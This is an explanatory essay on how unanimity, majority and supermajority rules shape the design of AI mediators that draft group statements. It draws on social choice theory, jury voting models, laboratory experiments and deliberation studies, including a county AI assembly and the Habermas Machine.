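# How AI mediators should behave under unanimity and majority rules

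## Decision rules and what an AI mediator does before a vote

An AI mediator is a language-model system that takes in the views of a group's members and drafts statements or summaries for them before they make a joint decision. A committee might use one to word a resolution, or a citizens' assembly might use one to turn hundreds of comments into a page of recommendations. A group statement is a text drafted to express what the group as a whole can endorse. Whether the group adopts it depends on the group's decision rule, which sets how many members must approve a proposal for it to pass. If too few approve, the status quo remains, which may be last year's budget, the existing policy, or no policy at all.

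The decision rule matters to the design of an AI mediator because it determines how many members must approve a draft. A draft that three of five members love and the other two hate passes under majority rule but fails under unanimity. One way of drafting may therefore not suit every group.

### Who can pass a proposal and who can block it

A library board of five members must decide whether to open on Sundays. Under majority rule, a proposal passes if more than half the members approve, so any three can pass it and any three can block it. Under unanimity rule, a proposal passes only if every member approves, so any one member can block it. A supermajority rule requires a stated share above one half. If that share is four fifths, any four members can pass the proposal and any two can block it. In general, if a proposal needs *k* approvals in a group of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block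 it.

A member is pivotal when their vote changes the outcome, given how the others vote. On the library board, that happens under majority rule only when the other four split two to two, and under unanimity only when the other four all approve.

Many groups that decide "by consensus" use a looser rule than unanimity. A member who dislikes a proposal may stand aside, letting it pass without endorsing it, often with their reservations noted in the minutes. Only an outright objection blocks it. Similarly, when the Council of the European Union requires unanimity, as it does on taxation, a government that abstains does not block the measure. A mediator drafting under these rules therefore needs a text that every member can tolerate, even if some don't like it.

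Criminal juries in the United States are the standard example of unanimity. Since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, state courts, like federal courts, have required a unanimous jury to convict someone of a serious offence. The US House of Representatives passes ordinary bills by a majority of the members who vote.

A civic assembly in Washington State recently used a supermajority rule. It met over three weekends in spring 2026 to advise Snohomish County on its own use of AI. The nonprofit Civic Genius recruited 40 residents by lot, and 29 of them took part in the final vote. Each recommendation needed at least 80% support, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (2026). Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, which draws on an interview with the director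 of Civic Genius, gives the threshold as "over 80 percent". The organisers' own page, the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, dates from before the vote and does not give a threshold. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement of a later public discussion, mentions only "strong consensus".

If all 29 members voted, a recommendation needed 24 votes to pass, whether the rule was "at least" or "over" 80%, because 23 votes come to 79.3% and 24 to 82.8%. Six members could therefore block one. Thirty-five recommendations passed. One that failed would have had the county use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace whole departments or job classes. It got 79%, or 23 of 29 votes, one short of passing.

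According to Barrett and Greene, only one recommendation was unanimous. It said that the county should use AI only where, all things considered, it is the best solution. On the same ballots, unanimity rule would have sent only that recommendation to the county council, while majority rule would have sent the 35 plus everything that scored between 50% and 80%. (KNKX counted several dozen of those, which is hard to reconcile with Sanford's total of "more than 50" recommendations.) But the ballots would probably have been different under another rule, because members edited the recommendations at their tables before voting, and people who need 24 votes will edit a text differently from people who need 15, or all 29.

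### Why a group might want one rule or another

The best-known formal argument for majority rule is a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. It shows that, for a choice between two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. Universal domain means the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes. Anonymity means the result stays the same if voters swap votes. Neutrality means that if every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too. Positive responsiveness means that if some voters move towards an alternative and the rest don't change their votes, the result never moves away from that alternative, and a tie breaks in its favour.

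Unanimity rule violates neutrality, which requires that reversing every vote also reverses the result. If four members of the library board vote to open on Sundays and one votes against, the library stays closed. If all five switch their votes, it still stays closed. The rule favors the status quo, and a group may have good reason to want that; the encyclopedia's example is the presumption of innocence. American juries don't quite fit this example, because an acquittal also needs every vote. That arrangement treats the two verdicts alike but violates positive responsiveness, because a jury that hangs at six to six still hangs at eleven to one.

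Under the theorem, anyone who wants all four properties must accept majority rule, but the theorem doesn't require a group to want one of them, neutrality between keeping the status quo and changing it.

The political scientist Douglas Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which rule best serves a member's own interests when the member does not yet know what proposals will come up. A member loses when the group rejects a proposal the member supports or passes one the member opposes. Rae assumed that each member is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, independently of the others, and that all losses are equally bad. Under these assumptions, majority rule gives the member the lowest chance of losing. This result is called the Rae-Taylor theorem, named also for Michael Taylor, who gave a general proof. Straffin (1977), in *Majority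 rule and general decision rules*, extended the comparison to every possible decision rule and found that majority rule is the single best rule when the group has an odd number of members.

On the five-member library board, the four other members can vote in 16 equally likely ways, and in 11 of them at least two approve. Under majority rule, a member who supports a proposal therefore sees it pass 11 times out of 16, and by symmetry a member who opposes one sees it fail equally often. Rae gives the same 11/16 for a committee of five. The same count gives these chances for the other rules.

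| Approvals needed | Refusals that block | Member wants the proposal, it fails | Member opposes the proposal, it passes | Member loses either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 5/32 | 5/32 | 10/32 (31%) |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 11/32 | 1/32 | 12/32 (38%) |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 15/32 | 0 | 15/32 (47%) |

Unanimity ensures, as its defenders want, that nobody has to live with a change they voted against, but it also blocks nearly every proposal. Whether it blocks too many depends on whether all losses hurt equally, and Rae observed in a footnote that a conservative would probably count an unwanted change as worse than an unwanted delay. If the change is *w* times as bad, the expected loss, in thirty-seconds, is 5 + 5*w* under majority rule, 11 + *w* under the four-fifths rule and 15 under unanimity. Majority rule is therefore best when *w* is below 1.5, the four-fifths rule when *w* is between 1.5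 and 4, and unanimity when *w* is above 4. Someone who stands to lose their home to a road scheme could easily put *w* above 4.

The other assumptions can fail too. If the same three board members always vote together against the same two, the two lose every contested vote under majority rule, so a rule that is good for the average member can still be bad for them. Some members may also have more at stake than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that total utility is then highest under a weighted majority rule, in which each member's vote counts in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose.

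Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), gave the classic account of why a reasonable person might want unanimity for some decisions and a lower threshold for others. They distinguish two costs. External costs are those a member expects to bear because of what others do, including group decisions that go against the member. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* treats each cost as a function of the number of people who must agree. As that number rises, external costs fall, reaching zero at unanimity because any member can veto a decision. Decision-making costs rise, slowly at first and then steeply. The best rule for a given person and a given kind of decision minimizes the sum of the two costs.

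The steep part of the curve comes from bargaining. Under majority rule, a board member who demands a reserved parking space in exchange for a yes vote will probably not get it, because the others can turn to somebody else. Under unanimity, the group needs every member's vote, so each member can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock also count failed bargains as part of the cost, and they suspect that the total could approach infinity in a sizeable group.

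Considering only one of the two costs leads to an extreme rule. The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* says that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement cost nothing. *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that dictatorship would be the best rule if only the cost of reaching agreement mattered. When both costs matter, the best rule depends on what is being decided. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and to accept less for the ordinary business of government.

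The model is a useful way of thinking, but it is hard to put numbers on. Rae doubted that the two costs can be added on any single scale. The model also assumes that people choose the rule before they know which side they will be on. Someone who already expects to be outvoted on most things will see the external costs differently.

### What the mediator does, and what it could aim at

An AI mediator can reduce the work of reaching a decision. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine, an experimental mediator built at Google DeepMind, produced group statements in seconds, where human mediators took several minutes. On Buchanan and Tullock's model, faster drafting makes unanimity more attractive only if it saves more work near unanimity than under other rules. If a mediator saves the same ten hours under every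 rule, the whole curve moves down but its lowest point stays at the same rule. A tool that finds wording quickly saves the most work when wording was the obstacle. It helps much less when a member is holding out for something else, like the board member who wants the parking space.

Tessler and colleagues define the mediator's job fairly narrowly. It combines the members' individual views into statements of common ground and puts these to the members for approval. It does not collect the views or manage the live discussion. A system that manages speaking turns tracks who has spoken and for how long, and may invite a quiet member to speak, while a drafting system writes the text that members will vote on. A group could use both, and either could fail while the other worked well. For instance, everybody might get equal time to speak, but the draft might then leave out what two of them said.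 "AI mediator" here always means the kind that drafts.

Such a mediator has no vote and does not change the group's decision rule, but it may have a rule of its own. Some mediators write many drafts and use a selection rule to pick the one that the group will see. This selection rule may not match the group's decision rule. For example, a designer could have the software pick the draft with the highest average rating, even though any single member of the group can block it.

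What the draft should try to achieve is a further choice, and there are three plausible aims.

One aim of the mediator is to reach agreement by finding a text that enough members will approve, or as many as possible. This can conflict with its other aims because the easiest way to win over the last objector is often to leave out or blur the point they care about.

Another goal of an AI mediator is to represent dissent, so that readers of the text can tell who disagrees, about what, and why. This creates a conflict because a well-stated objection may turn undecided voters against the proposal, while the objectors get a place in the record but no change in the decision.

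The Snohomish assembly, which worked with human facilitators, did some of this outside its main list. Its final report included the recommendations that had won between 50% and 80%, under the heading "broad support". A few members who felt that the facilitators had dismissed their concerns about data centres wrote environmental recommendations on their own time. KNKX reports that, after some back-and-forth, the facilitators agreed to print these as a separate appendix.

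The remaining aim is to protect minorities by giving their views more influence on the draft than their numbers would. Tessler and colleagues note that a designer could build this into the step that combines members' preferences. But a draft changed far enough to suit two members of the library board may lose the approval of one of the three others it needs under majority rule. If all three still approve it, the two have gained a say over the outcome that the board's own rule did not give them.

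## How the decision rule changes what members reveal

An AI mediator relies on what members tell it, and the decision rule affects how much of the truth they have reason to tell. Economists and political scientists have studied this mostly in juries. In this work, each juror has noticed something the others may have missed, and all of them want the right verdict, though they may disagree about how much proof is enough. The problem arises in the vote itself, even before any discussion.

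### Three jurors who cannot talk

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) presents a model in which requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant, though many people think unanimity protects the innocent.

Suppose three jurors, Ada, Ben and Cal, are trying a defendant who is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror privately gets a signal, an overall impression of the evidence, which is either "guilty" or "innocent" and is right 70% of the time. The jurors don't talk. If too few vote to convict, the defendant goes free. Each juror also has a threshold of reasonable doubt, the probability of guilt above which that juror would rather convict. For now, the threshold is 0.5 for all three.

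Ada's signal is "innocent", which on its own puts the chance of guilt at 0.3. Under unanimity, her vote is pivotal only if Ben and Cal both vote to convict, and if they vote by their signals, both must have seen "guilty". A guilty defendant produces this combination of three signals with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and an innocent one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The chance of guilt when Ada's vote is pivotal is therefore 0.147/0.210, or 0.7. She would rather convict in that case, so she should vote against her own signal.

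Under majority rule, her vote decides the outcome when Ben and Cal split. Their signals cancel out, leaving a 0.3 chance of guilt, so she votes to acquit, as her signal suggests.

Ben and Cal can reason the same way, so "everyone votes by their signal" is not an equilibrium under unanimity. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no member can do better by changing only their own part. "Everyone always votes to convict" is not an equilibrium either, because the others' votes would then carry no information and Ada should go back to trusting her signal. The equilibrium lies between the two, with jurors who saw "innocent" voting to convict some of the time. The calculation below assumes signals that are right 70% of the time and a threshold of 0.5.

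| Jurors, all of whom must agree | How often a juror with an "innocent" signal votes to convict | Innocent defendants convicted if votes followed signals | Innocent defendants convicted in equilibrium | Guilty defendants acquitted in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 2.7% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.07% | 19% | 48% |
| 12 | 82% | under 0.001% | 21% | 48% |

Feddersen and Pesendorfer warned of this pattern, in which both kinds of error are common under unanimity and a bigger jury can convict more innocent people. With three jurors, unanimity still convicts fewer innocent defendants than majority rule, which convicts 22% of the innocent and acquits 22% of the guilty. With six jurors, unanimity convicts 19% of the innocent, while a rule requiring four votes convicts 7%.

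Jurors in the three-person jury will still vote sincerely under unanimity if their threshold for convicting lies between 0.7 and 0.93, the chance of guilt when all three signals are "guilty". (Under majority rule the matching range is 0.3 to 0.7.) A juror who takes "beyond reasonable doubt" seriously may well have a threshold above 0.7. Sincere voting is harder to sustain in larger juries, though. In a jury of twelve, a juror with an "innocent" signal is pivotal only when the other eleven saw "guilty", and the chance of guilt is then above 99.9%. Hardly anyone would still vote to acquit at that probability.

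The problem is that Ada has to guess what Ben and Cal saw, when she could just ask them. The jurors aren't at fault. They all want the same thing, and under this rule their strategic votes slightly reduce the total number of errors in the three-person case.

### Letting the jurors talk first

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added two features of real trials to the model, mistrials and communication. If a split jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal, Ada's vote also matters when Ben and Cal both vote to acquit, which gives her a reason to vote to acquit when her signal is "innocent". Coughlan modelled communication as a straw poll, a non-binding vote whose totals the jurors see before the real vote.

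Suppose everyone answers the straw poll honestly. The jurors then know how many of the three signals were "guilty", and the chance of guilt is 0.07, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.93 for none, one, two or three of them. With thresholds of 0.5, all three want to convict when the count is two or more and acquit otherwise, so unanimity and majority rule give the same verdict in every case. Ada reports "innocent", learns that the other two saw "guilty", and votes to convict because two of the three signals were "guilty". Lying in the straw poll could only move the group away from the verdict she would choose.

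Coughlan concluded that either addition lets jurors vote according to their honest view of the evidence under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then avoids errors better than any alternative. In the three-juror example with a straw poll, however, the two rules perform equally well.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) explain in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* that the jurors in Coughlan's model share information fully under any rule if they would all choose the same verdict for every possible set of signals. Their thresholds need not be equal. In the three-person case, jurors with thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65 never disagree, because no count of signals puts the chance of guilt between those two numbers. Jurors with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75 do disagree, since two "guilty" signals satisfy only one of them. If jurors disagree like this and all know one another's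 thresholds, they do not share information fully under any rule.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen use a starker jury example to show why. Two cautious jurors will convict only if all three jurors' signals read "guilty", while the third, eager juror will convict if at least one does. Under unanimity, the eager juror's report matters only when both cautious jurors saw "guilty", because otherwise they will acquit whatever the report. In that case the eager juror wants a conviction and can get one only by reporting "guilty" too. An eager juror who saw "innocent" will therefore lie. The cautious jurors can work this out, so they stop believing the report.

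In most committees, people are not sure what the others want. Austen-Smith and Feddersen therefore assume that each juror is cautious with probability *q* and eager otherwise, and that no juror knows another's type. Under majority rule, there are then two situations in which an eager juror who saw "innocent" can change the verdict by lying.

- Both others are cautious and saw "guilty". The lie produces a conviction, which the eager juror wants.
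- Both others are eager and saw "innocent". The lie again produces a conviction, but no signal points to guilt, so even an eager juror would regret it.

If *p* is the probability that a signal is right, then given the juror's own "innocent" signal, the first situation has probability *q*²*p*(1 − *p*) and the second has probability (1 − *q*)²[*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³]. The juror does best to be honest if the second probability is at least as large as the first. For cautious jurors who saw "guilty", the condition is the same with *q* and 1 − *q* swapped. When signals are right 70% of the time, everyone tells the truth if *q* is between about 0.43 and 0.57. When they are right 90% of the time, the range widens to about 0.26 to 0.74, because the other jurors are more likely to have seen the same signal, and a lie is then more likely to mislead jurors who share the liar's aims.

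Under unanimity, a juror who is eager to convict can falsely report "guilty" without risk. If the discussion reveals that the other two jurors both saw "innocent", the eager juror can still block the conviction by voting to acquit. The false report therefore changes the verdict only when the juror wants it changed, so uncertainty about the others does not discourage lying.

This holds well beyond the example. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that under unanimity a committee can have an equilibrium in which everyone reveals everything only if its members are certain never to disagree once all the information is out. The theorem assumes that:

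- any mix of preferences and signals is possible;
- some information would persuade everybody to leave the status quo;
- nobody is so partisan that no evidence could sway them;
- members agree about which way each piece of evidence points, though not about how much of it they need.

The members speak once, all at the same time, and nobody votes in a way that could never help them. If full honesty is possible under unanimity, it is also possible under every other threshold. The majority-rule example shows that the reverse is not true, since full honesty is possible there under majority rule but not under unanimity.

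How much this matters for an actual committee is less clear. The theorem rules out *full* honesty under unanimity but leaves open whether members would reveal most of what they know or very little, which Austen-Smith and Feddersen list among their unanswered questions. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, report that Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani studied a two-person committee in which members convey some but not all of their information, and talking still helps.

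Majority rule does not guarantee truthfulness either. In Adam Meirowitz's *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007), truthful equilibria exist only if people of every preference type are optimistic that most of the group shares their type. That condition seems hard to meet in a group where one side knows it usually loses. In Odora's model in *Deliberation and Voting*, voters agree about the right choice in some circumstances and divide by ideology in others. Once the electorate is large enough, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any rule.

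All of these models treat discussion as cheap talk, which means that members can make any claim without penalty and nobody can check it. The case against unanimity depends on this assumption, and the comparison between the rules can reverse when members hold evidence that they can hide but not forge. Suppose each juror in the last example holds a document, and the others treat silence as a sign that it points to innocence. Under unanimity, a cautious juror with a document that points to guilt has no reason to hide it, since that juror can block a conviction anyway. An eager juror with a document that points to innocence gains nothing by hiding it, because the others will assume that it points to innocence. The jurors therefore reveal every document. Under majority rule, the cautious juror cannot block a conviction alone. If the other two are eager and their documents point to innocence, hiding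 the third document secures the acquittal that the cautious juror wants.

### A mediator who recommends votes

So far, the jurors have communicated only by announcing their signals at the same time. Gerardi and Yariv asked what a group could achieve with any form of communication, including several rounds of talk, private messages, and an impartial mediator. This mediator is a device in a proof that collects private reports and recommends votes, unlike the software that drafts a group statement.

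Their argument is short enough to follow on the five-member library board.

1. Each member privately tells the mediator what they know and what they want.
2. The mediator turns the five reports into a decision, using a formula that everyone knows in advance. The formula may include a lottery.
3. The mediator privately recommends a vote to each member. Whatever mix of recommendations some other scheme would have used, the mediator can replace it with the same recommendation for everybody, "approve" or "reject", matching the decision that the mix would have produced.
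4. The members vote.

Suppose that the rule requires three approvals and the mediator tells all five members to approve. If one of them disobeys, the proposal still passes with four votes. If the mediator tells everyone to reject and one disobeys, it still fails. Nobody gains by disobeying, and the same is true if the rule requires two or four approvals. Members might still lie in step 1, but whether they gain by lying depends only on how the formula turns reports into decisions, not on the voting threshold. So the board can reach the same outcomes in equilibrium whether the threshold is two, three or four. In a group of *n*, this holds for every threshold from two to *n* − 1.

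Unanimity differs from the other voting rules because one refusal blocks the proposal. A member advised to approve must therefore prefer approval, on average, given what they know and what they can infer from the recommendation about everyone else's reports. This extra condition can rule out outcomes but cannot add any.

An example adapted from Gerardi and Yariv illustrates the condition. Each of four jurors gets a signal that is right three times out of four. The mediator ignores the fourth juror's report and recommends conviction to everybody if at least two of the first three report "guilty". If the fourth juror saw "innocent" and hears "convict", the chance of guilt is 9/14, or about 64%. In Gerardi and Yariv's version, this juror prefers to convict when the chance of guilt is above 60%, and so follows the recommendation. With a threshold of 70%, the juror would rather acquit. That juror's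 vote to acquit doesn't change the verdict if conviction takes three votes out of four, but it frees the defendant if conviction takes all four.

Gerardi and Yariv also show that the group doesn't need a trusted mediator as long as no single vote can block a decision. One round of public announcements is enough. Two members each include a random number in their announcements, which lets the group run any lottery the formula requires. The result also holds for more than two options, under any rule that doesn't let a single voter veto an option everyone else supports. Such rules include plurality voting and the Borda count, which awards points by rank, so the result applies to a group that uses one of them to choose among several drafts.

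The obvious objection is that the proof relies on people voting for outcomes they don't want. Gerardi and Yariv give an extreme example themselves, in which twelve jurors have no private information, nine want to acquit and three want to convict. By the proof's logic, the mediator could tell all twelve to convict. If conviction required anywhere from two to eleven votes, no juror would have a reason to disobey, because no single vote would change the verdict. It is hard to believe that jurors would behave this way. If each juror simply votes for the verdict they prefer, which can never hurt them, the outcome depends on the rule. The defendant is convicted if conviction requires three votes or fewer, and acquitted if it requires more.

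There are two answers. The first is that people may like to be on the winning side when their vote makes no difference, so they lose nothing by obeying. The main answer assumes that every member could be persuaded either way by what the others know, and that any difference in what a member knows or wants would change that member's mind in some situation. Members can then follow the recommendations without using a strategy that some other strategy always matches or beats, and the equivalence still holds. Courts try to secure something like these conditions in jury selection by removing people who have already made up their minds.

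That seems a fair defence for juries. It is weaker for the library board, where one member may want Sundays free whatever the visitor figures show. The proof also has a limit whatever we assume about voters. It compares the outcomes that *could* occur under each rule if the group settled on the right way of communicating. It doesn't show that the group will find that way, or that it will choose the same outcome under both rules when several are possible.

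### What people did in laboratories

Two experiments tested these ideas. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, used coloured jars to stand for guilt and innocence. Subjects had to work out which of two jars the experimenters had picked. Each saw one ball, which matched the jar's colour 70% of the time. The groups had three or six members, decided by majority or by unanimity, and either voted straight away or held a straw poll first.

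Without a straw poll, subjects under unanimity often did what Ada does. When their ball pointed to the equivalent of innocence, they voted to convict a little over a third of the time in groups of three and about half the time in groups of six. The model predicts 31% and 65%, so the rate rose with group size as predicted, but by less. Because some subjects kept voting sincerely, and a single vote to acquit blocks a conviction under unanimity, there were fewer wrong convictions than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

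The straw poll tested Coughlan's claim, because these subjects all wanted the same thing and had nothing to gain by lying. Gerardi and Yariv report that the subjects tended to reveal their private information, though less fully than Coughlan's model predicts.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, gave subjects more freedom to talk and more reason to mislead. They compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, and varied the payoffs so that some groups had common interests and others had conflicting ones. When groups voted without talking, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the direction theory predicts. When subjects could talk first, the differences shrank considerably and decisions improved in all conditions. Subjects mostly wrote to the whole group and mostly revealed what they knew.

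This broadly fits Gerardi and Yariv's result, since talk reduces the differences between rules. It fits less well with the theory of strategic lying, because people with conflicting interests had reasons to distort the truth but mostly didn't. Perhaps they dislike lying or don't see how a lie would help.

*Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* reports an experiment that helps separate these explanations. Subjects knew that members of their committee had different preferences, and each could send one message before the vote. Lying was rare overall, but subjects fell into two groups. The great majority told the truth every time and tended to vote with the majority of announced signals. The sophisticated subjects lied consistently and voted in the way that served them best. This pattern suggests that most subjects told the truth because they didn't see the opportunity to gain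 by lying, more than because they disliked lying. It also means that the group will believe the few who do see the opportunity.

The subjects in these experiments were usually strangers, and they decided about jars or payoffs that the experimenters had made up. Discussions may go differently among people who know each other and will meet again. Mock-jury studies come closer to that kind of discussion.

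### Opinions sent privately to an AI mediator

Each member separately submits a written opinion to the Habermas Machine, which uses it to predict how that member would rank the candidate statements. This works only as well as the opinions reflect what members really think. A member can misrepresent facts, such as how many people would use the library on Sundays, or their own wishes, such as how much they would mind working then.

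Tessler and colleagues discuss how members might exaggerate their preferences. Members may gain by doing this if the mediator scores each draft by adding up their ratings. Suppose three board members rate draft A at 7 out of 10 and draft B at 5, while the other two rate A at 4 and B at 6. Draft A wins by 29 points to 27. If one of those two pretends to rate A at 0 and B at 10, draft B wins by 31 to 25. The Habermas Machine combines rankings instead of ratings, so this exaggeration would have no effect, because three of the five members would still rank A above B.

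Rankings prevent exaggeration but not all misreporting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from three or more options, and any of them can win, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. The theorem applies to an AI mediator because it chooses among many drafts. Members don't submit their rankings directly but write a paragraph, which also influences which drafts the mediator writes. Someone who can't gain by claiming to hate draft A may still gain by writing an opinion that keeps the mediator from writing draft A.

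Members may also gain from sounding outnumbered. Tessler and colleagues report that when the Habermas Machine revised its statements in response to written critiques, it tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. A member who knew this could write a critique as if they belonged to a neglected minority.

The group's decision rule changes these incentives even though the mediator's software stays the same. To apply Austen-Smith and Feddersen's argument to a private message, suppose a board member favours Sunday opening and has heard that a trial at another branch drew few visitors. Under majority rule, telling the mediator that the trial went well is risky. If everyone else has equally discouraging news, her false report could help to persuade three colleagues to pass a plan that even she would regret, and she could not stop it alone. Under unanimity, she can make the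 same false report, learn from the mediator's draft what the others know, and vote no if the news is bad.

In a meeting, someone could ask which branch ran the trial and how many people came. If members submit claims privately and the mediator puts them into a draft without attribution, nobody gets that chance. The mediator could ask for a source whenever a member states a fact, and show the source to the group. Members could then check some claims they would otherwise have to take on trust, and when evidence can be checked, unanimity need not suppress honesty.

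Keeping members' biases private can also help. Austen-Smith and Feddersen point out that making people declare their biases before a discussion works against full honesty, because people who might disagree share honestly only when they don't know who wants what. On that reasoning, a mediator should collect what members know about the facts before showing them who is on which side. This helps only under rules without a veto, and only if members haven't long known each other's views.

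Gerardi and Yariv's mediator, like the software, takes private reports and tries to bring everyone to the same vote. In their model, members tell the truth only when the formula that turns reports into decisions lets no one gain by lying. A designer would have to build that property in, and training a language model to write statements that people rate highly does not do so. Such a mediator may still get honest opinions, as the experimenters mostly did. The people who tested the Habermas Machine had little reason to mislead it, since no policy depended on the statements they approved. A board deciding its own working hours has more at stake, and members who can't work out how to slant their opinions can now ask a chatbot to do it.

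## How groups talk and bargain under unanimity and majority rule

Jurors in the formal models announce a signal and then vote, but real jurors argue for hours, interrupt each other, get tired and sometimes change their minds. Experimenters have studied how the decision rule affects deliberation by giving similar groups the same task under different rules.

### What a jury does once enough members agree

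*Inside the Jury* (1983), by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, reports the most elaborate of the early jury experiments. The researchers recruited 828 people from jury pools in three Massachusetts counties, divided them into 69 juries of twelve and showed every jury the same three-hour film of a re-enacted murder trial. In the case, a man had threatened the defendant with a razor in a bar. The two met there again that evening and went outside, where the defendant stabbed the man to death. The defendant pleaded self-defence. A third of the juries needed all twelve votes for a verdict, a third needed ten and a third needed eight.

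Two law professors, Moss (1984) in *Book Review* and Saltzburg (1985) in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, reviewed the book and disagreed about how much it proved. Saltzburg's review reprints the main results.

| Votes needed | Average discussion | Average dissenters left at the verdict | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
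| 12 of 12 | 138 min | 0 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 of 12 | 103 min | 1.6 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 of 12 | 75 min | 2.9 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 |

Juries reached the most common verdict equally often under all three rules, but they differed in how long they talked and how many jurors still disagreed at the end. Juries that needed eight votes finished with about nine on average, so they generally stopped soon after they had enough.

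Longer discussion isn't automatically better, since it naturally takes more time to persuade twelve people than eight. The more telling evidence is what the unanimous juries did after eight members agreed, when a jury under the loosest rule could have gone home. Moss reports that 27% of their requests for further instructions came after that point, along with 25% of the corrections of mistakes and 34% of the discussion of reasonable doubt. In over 30% of the unanimous juries, the final verdict was not the one that the eight had favoured. (Some of these may be juries that hung.)

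Juries that didn't need unanimity voted earlier and were slightly more likely to organise the discussion around rival verdicts instead of going through the evidence first. In these juries, members of small factions spoke less and large factions grew faster. Hastie and colleagues suggest that a faction needing only eight or ten votes has no reason to answer every objection and can get away with bullying.

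When the US Supreme Court allowed states to convict on nine or ten votes in 1972, the justices disagreed about whether jurors would keep deliberating once they had enough votes. Justice White expected majorities to outvote a minority only after reasoned discussion had stopped persuading anyone, while Justice Douglas expected discussion to end when the majority had its votes. Moss thinks the experiment supports Douglas. Saltzburg is less sure, because most of the jurors seem to have served before and probably knew that unanimity was normal. When they were told that eight votes were enough, they may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to stop at eight. Saltzburg would have liked the experiment to include juries told to keep listening after reaching the required number, and drafted an instruction for them.

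The other dispute is about accuracy. The legal experts whom Hastie and colleagues consulted thought second-degree murder was the right verdict and first-degree murder was too harsh. Only juries without a unanimity requirement returned a first-degree verdict. Saltzburg replies that a reasonable jury could have reached any of the four available verdicts on this evidence. The groups also differed before discussion, when 28% of jurors in the ten-vote group favoured first-degree murder, compared with 21% in the unanimous group and 17% in the eight-vote group.

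Hastie and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at juries that began with at least four supporters of first-degree murder. None of the five unanimous juries in this group returned that verdict, but four of the eleven others did. This is thin evidence, because even if the rule made no difference, four such verdicts spread at random over the 16 juries would all fall among the eleven about 18% of the time. If looser rules produce harsh verdicts, it's also odd that the loosest rule produced only one. The findings about time and participation seem much safer than the claim that unanimous juries get the answer right more often.

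### Who speaks, and who gets heard

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, asked whether unanimity also helps people who are outnumbered by gender rather than opinion, as women often are on committees. They put 470 people into 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each, and used dice to assign each group to majority rule or unanimity. Each group had to choose the fairest principle for redistributing money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The members talked for 25 minutes on average, each on a separate audio track, and then voted by secret ballot.

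With five people, an equal share of the talk is 20% each.

| Women in the group | Majority: each woman | Majority: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

A lone woman spoke much more under unanimity than under majority rule. But in groups of four women and one man, each woman spoke less under unanimity, because the man took nearly 29% of the time. Under unanimity, each woman's share stayed between 17% and 18% in every mixed group, while each man's share rose as the number of men fell.

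Karpowitz and colleagues attribute this to how the rule helps anyone who is outnumbered. Under unanimity the group needs every vote, so it has to hear from a lone woman or a lone man. Moving from majority rule to unanimity raises a lone woman's share of the talking from well below equal to nearly equal, and a lone man's from nearly equal to far above it. The researchers suggest that women take the rule as a reason to contribute something, while men take it as a reason to contribute as much as possible. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

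Influence followed the same pattern. Afterwards, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were the minority, a woman was named most often in 25% of groups under unanimity and 13% under majority rule. A lone woman was never named most often under majority rule. Where women were the majority, a woman was named most often in 53% of groups under unanimity and 73% under majority rule. Differences in speaking time accounted for about 59% of the effect.

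Interruptions seem to be part of the reason. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that when women were few under majority rule, they had a negative balance of interruptions, and both they and others saw them as less influential. A summary by Oliphant, Mendelberg and Karpowitz adds that men began to treat women with more respect under majority rule when there were enough women to control the vote. Under unanimity, outnumbered men had a veto and didn't change how they treated women.

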